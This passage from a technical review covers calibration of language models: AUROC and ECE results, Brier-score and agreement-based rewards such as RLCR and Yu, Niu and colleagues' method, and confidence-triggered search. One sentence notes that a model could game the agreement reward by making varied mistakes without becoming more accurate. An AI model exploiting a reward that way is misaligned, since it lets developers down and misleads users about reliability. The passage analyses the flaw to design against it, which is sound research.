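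Plaut and colleagues calculated probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so renormalising might remove some of the exceptions in their results, such as Mixtral and SOLAR. It can't explain the results for stated confidence or hedging, which don't depend on how probabilities are normalised. The pattern also fails on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where the five models had accuracies between 84% and 89% and even the renormalised AUROC had almost no relation to accuracy. When models are this close in accuracy, AUROC has to be measured to find out which one ranks its answers better.

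### Training models for calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. A confident error costs no more than a hesitant one, so the model has no incentive to report doubt. The simplest remedy is to have the model state a confidence q and subtract the Brier score from its reward:

reward = correctness label − (q − correctness label)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

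p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. The maximum is p², which grows with p, so the model also gains nothing by choosing an answer that is unlikely to be right. The RLCR method uses this reward. Rewarding Doubt, another method, also trains the model to match its stated confidence to correctness.

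In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) object that stated confidence depends on wording. A Llama model trained with RLCR gave different confidence scores to responses that expressed the same answer. Yu, Niu and colleagues instead train the model so that agreement among its responses better indicates correctness.

For each question, the model writes eight responses. A right response earns the usual reward plus the fraction of the other seven that agree with it. A wrong response earns only the fraction that disagree with it. Suppose four responses are right and the other four give the same wrong answer. Each wrong response disagrees with four of the other seven and earns 0.57. If the four wrong responses all gave different answers, each would earn 1. The model therefore learns to give consistent answers when it is right and varied ones when it is wrong.

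With the agreement reward alone, a model that gets every question wrong could earn the maximum reward by making eight different mistakes, without becoming more accurate. Yu and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary reward for correctness and increase the weight of agreement during training, as right answers become more common.

Three models were trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and tested on new HotpotQA questions and three other datasets. The questions in all four datasets are open-ended, and the table shows averages over the four.

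| Training | Signal | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Qwen ECE | Qwen AUROC | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agreement | 0.173 | 0.747 | 0.259 | 0.788 | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| Correctness only | Agreement | 0.186 | 0.767 | 0.258 | 0.782 | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| Correctness and agreement | Agreement | 0.108 | 0.834 | 0.111 | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.805 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Stated confidence | 0.197 | 0.777 | 0.122 | 0.760 | 0.133 | 0.802 |
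| RLCR | Stated confidence | 0.163 | 0.702 | 0.199 | 0.703 | 0.184 | 0.675 |

The first and third rows use the same signal, so they give a fair comparison of the models before and after training. ECE fell by 35% to 57%, and AUROC rose by 0.06 to 0.09. Rescaling the scores alone would not have raised AUROC, so the training made agreement a better indicator of whether an answer is correct.

Comparisons with the last two rows are less reliable because those rows use a different signal. The table also has no stated confidence for the untrained models, so it can't show how much RLCR or Rewarding Doubt improved them. The work by Finlay and colleagues described earlier is better evidence for rewarding stated confidence.

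In the second row, rewarding correctness alone changed average ECE very little, raising it by 0.013 for Llama and 0.005 for Mistral and lowering it slightly for Qwen, although Yu and colleagues start from the premise that it worsens calibration. This doesn't settle the dispute about post-training, because all three models were probably already post-trained and much of the harm might have happened earlier.

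Rewarding agreement as well as correctness reduced the accuracy gain from training. On HotpotQA, training for correctness alone raised the Llama model's accuracy from 18.8% to 30.8%, while training for both raised it only to 27.0%. The method also needs several responses per question to produce a confidence score, so it takes more computation than asking the model to state its confidence.

The supervised fine-tuning by Xie and colleagues takes less compute to use, because its confidence score is the probability of a single token. On open-ended questions, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and take the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". They tested whether this score could be used to decide when to look up documents before answering a trivia question. The model searched only if its confidence in its first answer was below a threshold, and kept the new answer only if its confidence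 in that one was higher.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Threshold | Questions that triggered a search | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.1 points |
| Original | 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.6 points |
| Original | Always search | 100% | 17.8 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.8 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.7 | 57.6% | 18.8 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.9 | 83.5% | 19.7 points |
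| Supervised fine-tuning | Always search | 100% | 19.8 points |

Nearly all of the original model's scores were close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly changed how often it searched. After fine-tuning, the user could choose almost any search rate, and searching on 58% of the questions gave 95% of the possible gain. Better ranking also contributed, as AUROC on these questions rose from 0.829 to 0.908.

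A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate confidence model to predict which answers are right, like the classifier that Zhang and colleagues used for abstention. This approach can't make the model's answers worse, but it needs labelled examples and, for a classifier like theirs, access to the model's internal activations.

### What developers report

Almost all of these measurements come from outside the companies that build the largest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figure in nine recent model reports, although each report covers dozens of benchmarks. The reports are for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3.

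The omission matters less for open-weight models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3, because anyone can run them and compute ECE and AUROC from their probabilities. With closed models, outsiders often have to rely on stated confidence. Dai and Wang's results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that measuring stated confidence can reveal serious overconfidence, but they don't show whether the models' token probabilities, which only the developers can easily check, are any better.

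Benchmark organisers can supply some of the missing calibration measurements. Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test from 2025 with mostly short-answer questions, reports calibration error based on models' stated confidence, alongside accuracy. It uses root-mean-square calibration error, so its figures are not comparable with an ECE on MMLU-Pro. The figures also depend heavily on how hard the questions are. A model that is right 10% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.80, even if it is well calibrated on easier questions.

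Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in the method. This would take developers little extra work on multiple-choice tests, since they already have the correctness labels and can save the probabilities of the answer letters from the same run. Developers should also report AUROC for the same answers, because recalibration can lower ECE without making a model's errors easier to find.
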